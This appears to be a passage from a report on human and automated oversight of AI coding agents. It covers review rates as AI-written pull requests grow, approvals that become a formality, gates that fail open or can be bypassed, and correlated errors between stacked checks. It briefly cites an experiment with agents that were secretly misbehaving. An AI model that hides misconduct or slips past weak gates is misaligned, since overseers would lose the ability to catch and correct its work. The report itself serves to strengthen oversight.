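False alarms also matter when a judge examines a large amount of work. Jarmak calculates that a judge with a 1% false positive rate will raise 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions it checks. If real problems are rare, most of its warnings will be false, and the people who investigate them may stop taking them seriously.

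The comparison with the textbook was also easier than most code review, because the judge had a written original to check against, whereas a judge reviewing a patch may have only a vague ticket. Meek and colleagues' figures are therefore a better guide to how well a judge would check a patch against a detailed specification than to how well it would decide whether the patch is a good idea.

### Human review when the volume doubles

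*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that wanted its developers to merge more code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

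By April 2026, active developers were creating an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The averages cover only the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. AI use probably doesn't account for all of the increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI use.

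The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The way the company reviewed code changed as well:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
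| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 by the end. The number people reviewed rose from 89 to 211, the number left unreviewed rose from 11 to 99, and the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65.

Quality didn't obviously fall. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These are weak measures, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They miss production incidents, faults that nobody has found yet, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The study also tracks how often AI tools reviewed code but doesn't measure whether those reviews were right.

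Pull requests with the company's AI label were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

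The review rate for a group the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already worked with less review than others before the tools the paper tracks were in use.

### When approval becomes a formality

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) explains how a required approval can lose its meaning without anyone breaking a rule. When changes arrive no faster than a reviewer can properly understand them, the person who approves a change can also explain it. When they arrive much faster, the reviewer still has to sign but no longer has time to understand them, and signs because the automated checks have passed.

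For example, a reviewer who has four hours a day and needs 20 minutes per change can handle 12 changes a day. If agents produce 60, each one gets four minutes. The approvals in the log will look the same as before, so a manager can't use them to tell whether anybody read the code. If something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the tests, which cover only what somebody wrote them to check. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, because no one had both the authority to approve the change and the capacity to understand it.

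They also argue that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because a passing result is quicker to read than the code. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time will therefore look at the results more and the code less.

Romanchuk and Bondar's model is conceptual and includes no measurements. They predict a sharp change once the volume passes some threshold, but they don't estimate the threshold. Data from He and colleagues fit the general direction of this prediction, since human review became rarer as AI review spread. The data don't show a collapse, because the number of pull requests with written comments went up. The company had also started to approve some changes automatically, which could explain part of the decline in human review even if people read just as carefully as before.

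A reviewer who approves a patch without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say, so such an approval doesn't prove that the review was a formality. About half of the company's pull requests were already approved without comment before the mandate.

Romanchuk and Bondar identify three options, each with drawbacks. An organisation can limit the number of changes to what people can review, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let software approve changes and accept liability as a company.

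A fourth option is to have people review only suspicious cases. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which this caught about 15% more bad behaviour than spreading the same attention over everything. The agents in that experiment were secretly misbehaving, so the gain may differ for ordinary code review.

### Gates that can't stop anything

A reviewer's judgment is useful only if a rejection prevents the change from taking effect. Jarmak takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The person must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence in time, decide freely and intend to do the job. If the person can't stop or change the action, clicking "approve" only records their agreement.

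Software gates can fail in the same way. In one of Jarmak's own systems, a program was supposed to block any code change until the agent had reproduced the bug. When a file the program needed was missing, it let every change through. In another, scripts could bypass an approval queue because some of the queue's components were missing. Both systems would have looked safe in a diagram, but two cases don't show how common such failures are.

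A team can find such gaps in a test environment by rejecting a change, removing a file that a gate needs or letting an approval expire, then checking whether the change still goes through. A gate that can't produce a pass or fail result should stop the work by default, although a broken gate will then also hold up good changes.

### Combining gates

Different gates suit different errors, so the order in which a team adds them should depend on what its agents get wrong:

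| Error | Most suitable gate | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The patch breaks something that used to work | The full test suite, run by the controller | Behaviour that no test covers |
| The agent changes a protected file | A comparison of changed files | Bad edits to permitted files |
| The program works only on the visible examples | Hidden tests | Faults that the hidden examples don't reveal |
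| The specification is wrong | A person who knows what the software is for | Problems that appear only once the code exists |
| The code works but is hard to maintain | A human reviewer with enough time | Problems spread over many small changes |

A model judge could help with the last two, for instance by comparing a patch with the original ticket and showing the reviewer any differences. The evidence is too limited to justify replacing the reviewer with a model.

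In practice, a second gate may share some of the first one's mistakes but not all of them. If two gates each accept a share *a* of wrong work, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the share that gets past both is

```
a² + ρa(1 − a)
```

The table applies this to the earlier 20-stage job, using the good gate and independent, unlimited retries. With two gates, work must pass both, and the correlation applies to both kinds of mistake.

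| Gates | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Two, identical mistakes | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 7% | 87% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 10% | 95% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second gate provides about half the benefit of an independent one. It also adds false rejects. If Meek and colleagues' pipeline had required both judges to approve each statement, it would have sent back 52 of the 95 instead of about 40. Some of the extra rejections would have been correct, but the data don't show how many.

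Two gates that rely on the same information are likely to make the same mistakes. If a model misreads a ticket and writes tests based on that misreading, a patch with the same misreading will pass them, and a judge that sees only the patch and the tests may accept it too. Using a different model as the judge may help, but giving the judge the original ticket probably helps more, because it can then detect that the tests check the wrong thing.

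Human reviewers can also come to miss the same errors as the other gates. A reviewer who approves every patch that passes the tests also approves every bad patch the tests miss, so the review adds cost and delay but no protection. One remedy is to have reviewers write down what they think could go wrong before they see the test results. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which prompts of this kind made participants less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI, though they disliked the most effective prompts.

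A team can measure how much its gates' misses overlap by planting known faults in a test copy of its pipeline and showing every fault to every gate. Suppose it plants 50 faults, and the tests and the reviewers each miss ten. If their mistakes were independent, about two faults would get past both. If eight get past both, the reviewers are mostly repeating the tests' work, and the team would gain more by changing what the reviewers look at than by adding another reviewer.
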